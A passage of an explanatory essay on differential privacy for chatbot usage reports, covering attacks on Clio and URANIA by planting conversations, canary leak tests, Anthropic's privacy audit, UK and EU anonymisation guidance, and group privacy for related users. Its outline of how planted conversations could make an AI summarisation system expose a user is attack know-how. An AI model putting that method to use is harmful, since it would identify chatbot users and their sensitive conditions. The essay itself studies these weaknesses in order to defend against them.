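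Both privacy budgets are far too large to give a meaningful guarantee. At ε = 25, one conversation can change the odds of an output by a factor of 72 billion, so an attacker could in theory go from a 1% suspicion to near certainty. On the scale mentioned earlier, any value above 10 leaves people highly vulnerable, and Dwork had in mind values of about 1 or less. The researchers chose large values to compare URANIA with Clio's privacy check, and they say such values would probably offer too little protection in practice.

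The test therefore shows that even a small amount of noise disrupts this particular attack. A different attack might do better at ε = 25. A small ε would limit what any attack could reveal, with no experiment needed to confirm it.

An attacker can't weaken that limit by planting conversations, because the definition covers every dataset, including one in which the attacker wrote everything except the target's conversation. Tucker-Ray and colleagues add that prompt injection can't make URANIA's summaries reveal sensitive data, since the model that writes them is never given a transcript.

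Liu and colleagues' own attack, described earlier, found no clear difference between URANIA and the imitation of Clio, but that attacker only read the summaries. The advantage of differential privacy became obvious once an attacker could write some of the data.

### Leaks without an attacker

A usage report can expose people even if nobody interferes with it. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted "canaries", unique strings such as fake email addresses and phone numbers, in 60% of them. Mehta then grouped the conversations and searched the published summaries for exact copies of the canaries.

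When the summaries quoted examples from the conversations, they included canaries for 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. This is almost guaranteed, since a quotation from a chat containing an email address will often include the address. But only 51 of the 1,835 canaries (2.8%) leaked.

Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used pattern-matching software to delete email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings. No canaries leaked. The number of published clusters fell 41%, from 54 to 32, but the missing clusters contained only about 7% of the canaries and so probably a similar share of the conversations.

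The perfect score is weak evidence of privacy, because the deletion software had patterns written to match the canaries. The test also counts only exact copies as leaks. A summary that gave a patient's age, sex and disease would pass, even though the attack on Clio exploited leaks of that kind. Clio's descriptions aren't supposed to quote users, so we can learn little about Clio from the result. It does show that a company should never publish quotations from its users' chats as examples, and that basic redaction stops the crudest leaks.

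### Anthropic's audit

Anthropic has better evidence that its real reports are safe. Before publishing the clusters from its studies with Stanford, Oxford and METR, it asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the clusters. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and Anthropic says they didn't identify anyone.

The specialists did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the project. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project. As well as raising its minimum cluster sizes, the company plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases, and to try the specialists' method on future releases before publishing them.

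Anthropic also published its threat model, a document that defines what counts as a privacy failure and what kind of attacker the system should withstand. It lists four harms:

- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude or to something they discussed with it
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about the members of a small, recognisable group
- linking an organisation to an activity that isn't public, such as an unannounced product

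The attacker in this threat model knows how Clio works, has the best available AI models and can look up anything public, but sees only the Clio output that Anthropic publishes. The threat model doesn't cover Anthropic's internal use of Clio, including the version used for safety investigations.

Anthropic decided that planted conversations weren't a serious risk. An attacker wouldn't know what question the researchers were asking or when to plant anything, because Anthropic publishes the dates a study covers only afterwards. The planted conversations would then have to survive random sampling, form a large enough cluster and get past both automated and human review. Anthropic says such an attack is possible, but the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It also considered malicious researchers, but researchers never run Clio themselves, and Anthropic tests every study on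 WildChat first.

### The researchers' reply

*CLIOPATRA* responds that the audit didn't rule out the attack. The specialists at Imperial received finished clusters, so they couldn't plant conversations. Such an audit can find leaks in one release but can't show how the system would behave under an attack that nobody attempted.

The researchers also argue that Anthropic's new programme gives outsiders a motive and the means to plant conversations. Someone who helps to design a study, or a friend of theirs, may know its question and timing. Anthropic considered outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who design malicious studies, but not researchers who plant conversations. One fix would be to choose each study's dates only after they have passed.

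Their last argument is that Clio's privacy may depend on the difficulty of planting conversations, possibly millions of them, and that malicious actors reportedly do this already. As evidence, they cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. Anthropic's bans of millions of accounts also support this argument, though they show that it catches many of the people who try.

Anthropic is probably right that few people would go to this much trouble to learn one stranger's diagnosis, but as the researchers point out, this is a judgement about attackers and could become wrong even if Clio stays the same. In its reply to them, Anthropic accepted that such attacks pose a risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Better filters would make the attack harder, but they wouldn't put a limit on what it could reveal.

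### When does the law call a report anonymous?

Anthropic based its threat model on two pieces of official guidance, one British and one European. Both matter to companies because data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous data.

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses the "motivated intruder" test to judge whether data has been anonymised effectively. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the ICO tells organisations to imagine a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data, can search public sources and may question people who know the target. Possible intruders include stalkers, estranged partners, journalists and researchers who want to demonstrate a weakness. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of a law passed in June 2025.

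An attacker who knows someone's age, sex and symptoms fits the ICO's description well, since a relative or colleague would often know these things. An attacker who plants conversations fits less clearly, because the ICO mostly describes someone who investigates data after its release. But it also tells organisations to consider more capable intruders when the data is valuable, including some who would break the law.

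The ICO doesn't count an educated guess as a disclosure, even if the guess is right. Guessing 22% of the diseases from the symptoms, as a language model did, would therefore not count as disclosure. The cautious attack is different, because its answers came from the summaries and the attacker had good reason to be certain of them.

In the European Union, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines in July 2026. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data is safely anonymous if it passes three tests:

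- no record isolation: no combination of details in the data is unique to one person
- no linkage: nobody can match the data to information about the same person elsewhere
- no inference: nobody can use the data to draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual

Data that fails a test may still be anonymous, but the company has to investigate further. It can disregard methods of identification that would be impossible, be illegal, or take disproportionate time, money and labour. Anthropic's argument that planting conversations isn't worth the effort fits the last exception.

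Other parts of the draft favour the researchers. The EDPB warns companies not to assume that nobody is motivated to identify people, although companies may weigh the value of the information against the cost of getting it. It expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper. Protection also has to work for everyone in the dataset, so an attack can succeed even if it identifies only one person.

A single correct inference breaches the no-inference test only if it is reliable. In an example from the draft, an attacker infers the salaries of a company's staff but gets only one right and can't tell which, so the test isn't breached. An attacker who exposes two patients in 100 and knows which two is in a much stronger position. Whether the report still counts as anonymous would then depend on how likely anyone is to use the method, and Anthropic and the researchers disagree about that.

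The EDPB also suggests that the company check whether a conclusion came from a person's own data by producing the report twice, once with the person's records and once without them. If the same conclusion follows from both versions, it rests on general knowledge. For example, if a report says that green is a popular colour, a reader may infer that Connor likes green, even though the report contains nothing about him.

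This is nearly the comparison that defines differential privacy. The main difference is that the EDPB's check covers one conclusion about one person, so a company has to think of an attack before it can check for it. Differential privacy limits the difference between the two reports for every person and every conclusion at once. A small ε would make it much easier to argue that a report passes the no-inference test, though the draft's comparison doesn't specify how small.

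Like differential privacy, the draft lets a company use what it learns about people in general. In another example, a bank learns from anonymised records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay loans, then applies this to a new customer. The records can remain anonymous, but the bank's prediction about the customer is personal data. Data protection law would likewise apply if a chatbot company checked Anna's messages for a pattern it had found in an anonymous report.

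## What does the guarantee cover when conversations are related?

A differential privacy guarantee for one conversation weakens quickly for someone who has many conversations, and a guarantee for one account may do little for a man whose whole family discusses him with a chatbot. The mathematical guarantee still holds in both cases, but it covers only one conversation or one account, and a single secret affects several.

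### One person, many conversations

Suppose a company protects each conversation at ε = 1, and 30 of the conversations in its data are Anna's. To compare this dataset with one that contains nothing from her, remove her conversations one at a time. Each removal produces a neighbour of the dataset before it, so it can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. If D₀ is the full dataset, Dₖ is the dataset after k removals and δ is 0, then

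Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S]

Anna's total ε is therefore 30, which allows the odds of a suspicion about her to rise by a factor of about 11 trillion. Even with only ten conversations, the guarantee would allow a 1% suspicion to rise to 99.6%.

Researchers call this rule group privacy. NIST's glossary entry, based on the agency's 2025 guidance, describes it as a weaker guarantee for groups, with the degree of weakness depending on the group's size and the unit of protection. Here the group is one woman's conversations.

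The allowance δ grows even faster than ε. After k removals it becomes

δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

For Anna, this multiplies δ by about 6 trillion. A δ of one in a billion becomes about 6,000, and since no probability exceeds 1, the bound no longer limits anything.

How much of this loss Anna suffers depends on what her conversations have in common. If a classifier flags all 30, a published count of flagged conversations rises by 30, while the noise is usually 3 or less. If it flags only one, the count rises by 1, and she has the full protection of ε = 1 against anyone reading that count. People who keep returning to the same subject, such as an illness, a debt or a violent partner, lose the most protection.

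The draft of the guidance, NIST (2023), calls the unit of protection in many ways more important to real-world privacy than ε. In its example, one customer buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a coffee stand sells in a month. Protecting each sale hides whether the customer bought one latte more or less, but not whether they bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. Similarly, protecting single taxi trips hides one journey but not where the passenger lives.

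The draft also offers a test that works for chatbots, which is to check whether two situations that an observer would like to tell apart produce neighbouring datasets. If the unit is a conversation, "Anna asked about suicide once" and "Anna never asked" produce neighbouring datasets. "Anna asks every night" and "Anna never asked" don't, so the company needs user-level protection to hide the difference.

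URANIA protects single conversations, so its guarantee is weaker for a user who has many. At the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, with a total ε of 5 per conversation, the ε for a user with 30 conversations would be 150. The later study of image requests to Gemini had an ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, so the ε for 30 conversations would be no more than 1.2, ignoring δ. A small enough ε per conversation can therefore still give most users meaningful protection.

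### Capping each user's conversations

The usual way to get user-level protection is contribution bounding. The company keeps at most k conversations from each user, either the first k or a random selection, and discards the rest. With a cap of five, removing one user can lower the number of flagged conversations by up to five. The sensitivity is therefore five, and the Laplace noise needs five times the scale it would with a cap of one.

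The discarded data can cause a much larger error than the noise. Suppose a service has a million users. In one week, 900,000 of them have three conversations each and 100,000 have 30 each, for a total of 5.7 million. A classifier flags 0.1% of the light users' conversations and 0.5% of the heavy users', or 17,700 altogether. If the company chooses which conversations to keep at random, these are the average results at a user-level ε of 1:

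| Cap per user | Conversations kept | Flagged conversations kept | Share flagged | Noise is at most this, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 million | 1,400 | 0.14% | 3 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 5,200 | 0.16% | 15 |
| 10 | 3.7 million | 7,700 | 0.21% | 30 |
| 30 | 5.7 million | 17,700 | 0.31% | 90 |

A cap of five conversations per user discards 44% of all conversations and 71% of the flagged ones, because heavy users wrote most of the flagged conversations. The company would therefore underestimate the share of flagged conversations by nearly half. Counting each heavy user's five remaining conversations six times would remove this bias, but it would raise the sensitivity to 30, so the noise would be as large as with a cap of 30.

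For this service, a cap of 30 is best because an error of 90 is only 0.5% of 17,700. For a small country with 12 flagged conversations, the same noise would make the count useless, so a low cap would be better despite the missing data.

The rule for choosing conversations also matters when users want to avoid detection. If the company keeps only each user's first five conversations of the week, a fraudster can start each week with five harmless ones, such as requests for recipes, and the fraudulent ones that follow will be left out of the analysis.

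A company doesn't need the cap if it only counts users with at least one flagged conversation, as in the earlier counts of distressed users, because each account then adds at most one to the total.

Software that groups conversations by topic can't reduce a user to one answer so easily, because one person may write about several topics. Suppose a company capped URANIA at five conversations per user and wanted a user-level ε of 5. By group privacy, it would need an ε of 1 for each conversation. URANIA already missed more than nine in ten topics with a per-conversation ε of 5.

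NIST also points out in its draft that a cap that resets daily protects what someone does in one day but not what they do every day. It recommends protecting a user's total contribution as the safest default. But a "user" normally means an account. The suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting had two accounts, so at ε = 1 per account her total ε would have been 2.

### Ten relatives and one overdose

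Suppose a man called Daniel survives an overdose. That week, ten of his relatives, each with their own account, ask the same chatbot how to support him. The company publishes the number of users in their town who discussed a relative's overdose, with user-level protection at ε = 1. Nobody else in the town raised the subject, so the true count is 10. Without Daniel's overdose, it would have been 0.

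With Laplace noise at a scale of 1, a released value r is

exp(|r| − |r − 10|)

times as likely with the overdose as without it. For any release of 10 or more, that is e^10, or about 22,000. Suppose a colleague of Daniel's had a 1% suspicion about an overdose and knows that nobody else in the town would have mentioned one. On seeing a release of 10.6, the colleague can be 99.6% sure.

The release exposes Daniel even though the guarantee holds for all ten users. Each relative has the protection that the company promised. Without his sister's account, for example, the true count would be 9, and no release is more than 2.72 times as likely with her data as without it.

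He can't prevent this by deleting his own account, because his relatives' conversations would remain. If he has never used the chatbot, he has no account to add or remove, so the definition doesn't cover him as a protected unit.

If a man's relatives discuss him with the chatbot, any mathematical protection he has comes from theirs. If only his sister discussed him, the count would change by 1, and her protection at ε = 1 would extend to him. If ten relatives did, his protection would weaken to ε = 10. If the company applied the guarantee to each conversation instead of each user, and his sister had 30 conversations about him, those alone would weaken it to ε = 30.

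A larger count would help to hide Daniel, but only from an observer who didn't know the rest of the data. In a national total of 1,500, ten extra users would be hard to distinguish from chance variation, which has a standard deviation of about 39. Daniel's safety would then depend on the observer's ignorance, and the main attraction of differential privacy was that it avoided this dependence.

### Text that belongs to several people

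The company could protect people like Daniel more easily if it could tell which conversations concerned whom. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that written language is hard to divide this way. Differential privacy needs a boundary around each person's data, but one person's secret can appear in many people's messages and in different words, so nobody can say in advance how many records contain it. Whether repeating the secret is a breach also depends on who told whom and for what purpose, which the text often doesn't show.

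Suppose a user pastes in a group chat among 12 friends and asks the chatbot whether one of them is angry. The company has one conversation from one account, but the conversation contains 12 people's words. If the company treats it all as the user's data, the other 11 have no protection of their own. If the company divides the text by author, removing one friend's data means deleting that friend's messages and the replies that quote or answer them. Two of the friends may also have pasted the same chat into their own conversations with the chatbot.

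Brown and colleagues concluded that developers should train language models on text that people meant for the public, but a company that monitors private conversations doesn't have that option.

### Does differential privacy assume that people's data are unrelated?

Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011), in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, began a long dispute about what cases like Daniel's mean for differential privacy. The critics' argument runs as follows:

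1. A release protects someone's privacy only if an observer can learn little about that person from it.
2. What an observer learns about one person depends on how people's data are related, since ten relatives' conversations contain evidence about Daniel.
3. Differential privacy limits the effect of each person's own data, whatever the relations between people.
4. To protect privacy, a designer therefore has to assume something about how the data arise, for example that people's data are independent, or about what the observer knows.

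*Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, a set of lecture slides by Machanavajjhala (2012), states the underlying theorem that without such assumptions, no method can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness. For example, suppose a million users might all behave alike, so that either all of them discuss an overdose or none do. To keep an observer from learning whether one of them, Anna, discusses an overdose, the published count has to look almost the same whether the true count is 0 or 1,000,000, which makes it useless for monitoring.

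Mittal's post *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* also claims that differential privacy implicitly assumes that users' data are independent. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in the comments. He agreed that observers can learn more when data are related, but denied that this breaks the guarantee.

McSherry disagrees with the opening premise. He distinguishes data that come *from* a person from data *about* a person, and holds that differential privacy conceals only what comes from them. He doubts that the broader goal of concealing data about a person even counts as privacy. If someone's relative contributes DNA to a study, the study may reveal something about both of them, and whether that person has a right to stop the relative from taking part is an open ethical question. Daniel's sister could reasonably say that her need for advice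 is hers to discuss.

Mittal replied that in social, communication and genetic data, withholding one's own record often isn't enough to keep a secret. Engineers who apply differential privacy without checking whether this is true of their data may give users less protection than they expect.

### Learning a fact and changing a record

*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) found that both camps agree on all the mathematics but disagree about which of two comparisons the guarantee is supposed to limit.

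In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so an observer who learns either person's answer also learns something about the other's. But editing Ada's answer in the database doesn't change Byron's.

For an output O and person i's data Dᵢ, the critics want the inequality to hold for learning:

Pr[O = o | Dᵢ = d] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | Dᵢ = d′]

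Differential privacy guarantees it for editing, which statisticians write with "do":

Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d′)]

Learning that Daniel's sister discussed the overdose raises the expected count from 0 to 10, because the other nine family members probably discussed it too. Deleting her account lowers the count only from 10 to 9.

Tschantz and colleagues prove that ordinary differential privacy is equivalent to the editing inequality holding for every person and every population. The proof does not assume that people's data are independent. The learning inequality follows from differential privacy if the data are independent or if the observer already knows everyone else's data, but not in general.

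The ceilings given earlier, such as 2.7% for a 1% suspicion at ε = 1, hold against an observer who knows everyone else's data. Against a less informed observer, they hold only if the data are unrelated. An observer who knows less beforehand can therefore learn more from a release. Someone who already knows what nine of the relatives wrote has nothing left to learn about Daniel, while the suspicion of someone who knows nothing about the family can rise from 1% to 99.6%, both about Daniel's overdose and about whether his sister discussed it.

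The guarantee that still holds compares the observer's conclusions with and without one person's data, an approach that Tschantz and colleagues credit to Kasiviswanathan and Smith. Suppose the company releases 9.6. The observer would be 99.0% sure of the overdose if the sister's account was in the data, and 98.8% sure if the observer knew she had withdrawn it. Her choice to take part or not therefore hardly changes what the observer concludes.

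When data from different accounts are related, differential privacy still guarantees that removing one account will barely change the release or anything that follows from it, but it no longer guarantees that an observer will learn little about any one person.

Even that promise covers only a person's own data, not the effects they had on other people's data. In an example from Kifer and Machanavajjhala, which Tschantz and colleagues discuss, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie. Deleting Bob's records leaves the link between Alice and Charlie, which wouldn't exist without him. Similarly, if Anna invents a prompt that gets around a chatbot's safety rules and 500 people copy it, removing her account leaves the 500 copies, and an observer who recognises her style could trace them to her.

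McSherry and Tschantz and colleagues are right that the definition doesn't assume independence, but many people would want more than it promises, as the critics say. *Inferential privacy* limits what an observer can infer, and *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* notes that it can be much weaker than differential privacy suggests when data are correlated. A company that told users "nobody can learn anything about you from our statistics" would be promising inferential privacy but delivering only differential privacy.

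### Adding noise for related data

Several definitions try to supply the stronger protection. In 2012, Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed Pufferfish, which makes the designer state the assumptions openly. The designer lists pairs of secrets that an observer mustn't be able to tell apart, such as "Daniel took an overdose" and "he didn't", and a set of plausible models of how the data arise. As notes on a talk in *IHP “Nexus” Workshop on Privacy and Security* (2016) explain, the usual guarantee must then hold for every listed pair and every model. For secrets s and s′ and a model θ,

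Pr[M(D) ∈ S | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S | s′, θ]

The amount of noise depends on the model. Suppose the company believes that after an overdose, each of ten relatives independently has a 30% chance of discussing it with the chatbot. Laplace noise at a scale of b then meets the guarantee if

(0.7 + 0.3 · e^(1/b))^10 ≤ e^ε

At ε = 1, the smallest scale that works is about 3.3. If the company instead assumes that all ten relatives will discuss the overdose, it needs a scale of 10. The choice matters because the assumption may be wrong:

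| Company's assumption | Noise scale | Noise is at most this, 95% of the time | Daniel's ε if all ten discuss it | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for relatives | 1 | 3 | 10 | 99.6% |
| Each has a 30% chance of discussing it | 3.3 | 10 | 3 | 17% |
| All ten discuss it | 10 | 30 | 1 | 2.7% |

Dependent differential privacy, which Mittal developed with Changchang Liu and Supriyo Chakraborty, instead gives each pair of records a coefficient that compares how much one record reveals through the other with how much it reveals directly. For a simple count, the noise grows with the sum of the coefficients. If each of the ten relatives' records has a coefficient of 0.3 with each of the other nine, the noise scale at ε = 1 is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7.

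Mittal lists two limitations. The method assumes that the company and the attacker both know the coefficients exactly. Overestimating them only adds unnecessary noise, but underestimating them weakens the protection. The method also considers records in pairs, so it can miss relations that appear only among three or more records.

The researchers demonstrated the danger on real location data from Gowalla, a social network, by using people's friendships to infer users' private locations from differentially private answers. But their measure of leaked information was above zero even at ε = 0, when the answers reveal nothing about the data. In reply to a question from McSherry, Liu explained that the relations the attacker already knew leaked some information by themselves. No amount of noise in the answers could have prevented that part of the measured leak.

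Yang and colleagues' Bayesian differential privacy limits what an observer can infer about one record, however many of the others the observer knows, including none. Tschantz and colleagues describe a version that must hold for every possible population, including one of a million users who all behave alike. Protecting that population would make the count useless, as in the critics' theorem, so in practice the designer has to rule out some populations as implausible.

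These definitions are most convincing when the relations follow a known pattern. The abstract of *Privacy-preserving Analysis of Correlated data*, a talk on Pufferfish, gives the example of physical activity measured over time. *Privacy-preserving Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (Chaudhuri, 2017) gives the same example and adds social networks, where a neighbour's information reveals something about the user.

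A chatbot company could apply the same idea to one person's daily records. If periods of distress usually last about ten days, the company could hide whether Anna was distressed on a particular day by adding enough noise to cover roughly the days around it. That much noise would not hide that she had been distressed at some point during the year. Protecting her whole year would require enough noise to cover all 365 days.

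Relations between users are much harder to model, because the company doesn't know which accounts belong to Daniel's relatives. To find out, it would have to analyse who discusses whom, and the resulting map of families and friendships would be at least as sensitive as the count it was meant to protect.

The company also can't safely add less noise by assuming that observers are uncertain about the other users. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis, examines two privacy definitions that rely on this assumption and finds that both have undesirable consequences when data are correlated. It proposes a causal version to avoid the most direct problems.

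Group privacy offers a simpler solution that needs no model. At a user-level ε of 0.1, the combined data of any ten users have a total ε of 1, whether they are relatives, colleagues or strangers. The noise is ten times larger than at ε = 1, and usually 30 or less. Noise of 30 is a 2% error in a count of 1,500, which is a modest loss of accuracy for protecting most families. It would overwhelm a count of 12, but a count that small is also the kind that would expose Daniel.

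### One operator with 50 accounts

Group privacy also weakens the guarantee for misusers who run many accounts. Suppose one operator uses 50 accounts to write phishing messages, and the company protects each account at ε = 1. The operator's total ε is then 50. In a country where the classifier normally flags about 12 users a week for phishing, these accounts would raise the count to about 62. The noise added for privacy usually changes the count by no more than 3, and chance variation has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the rise would be obvious.

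The earlier limit on detecting a single misuser loosens in the same way. For an operator with k accounts, it becomes, ignoring δ,

detection rate ≤ e^(kε) × false positive rate

At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit rules out catching 90% of operators unless they have at least seven accounts each. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the threshold rises to 14 accounts.

How visible the ring is depends on which count the company examines. In a worldwide count of 1,500, an increase of 50 could easily be chance. If the ring's scheme is a new category, its 50 accounts would comfortably pass the earlier threshold of 12 users at ε = 1, but they would usually fall short of the threshold of 56 that applies when each user can contribute five categories.

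Investigators can use a clear rise in a count to decide which country and type of fraud to examine, though not to identify the accounts. They may then need to read fewer innocent people's conversations.

An operator could respond by sending everything through one account, which counts only once under user-level protection. If the company protects only conversations, the same account may stand out. The choice of unit therefore affects who is visible in the statistics. These are the total values of ε if each unit has ε = 1:

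| Whose secret | Unit is a conversation | Unit is an account |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with 30 conversations about depression | 30 | 1 |
| A fraudster with 1,000 conversations on one account | 1,000 | 1 |
| Daniel, whom ten relatives discuss once each | 10 | 10 |
| An operator with 50 accounts and 20 conversations on each | 1,000 | 50 |

User-level protection hides the woman with depression much better, but it hides the lone fraudster equally well. It leaves the operator of many accounts exposed, along with any innocent group of similar size. If 50 members of a bereavement group ask a chatbot about the same death, they raise a count just as much as 50 accounts in a phishing ring do.

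A company might try to improve protection by treating all accounts that share a payment card as one unit. An honest person with separate accounts for work and home would then have a total ε of 1 instead of 2. An operator who paid for all 50 accounts with the same card would also have a total ε of 1, and the ring would no longer be visible in the count.
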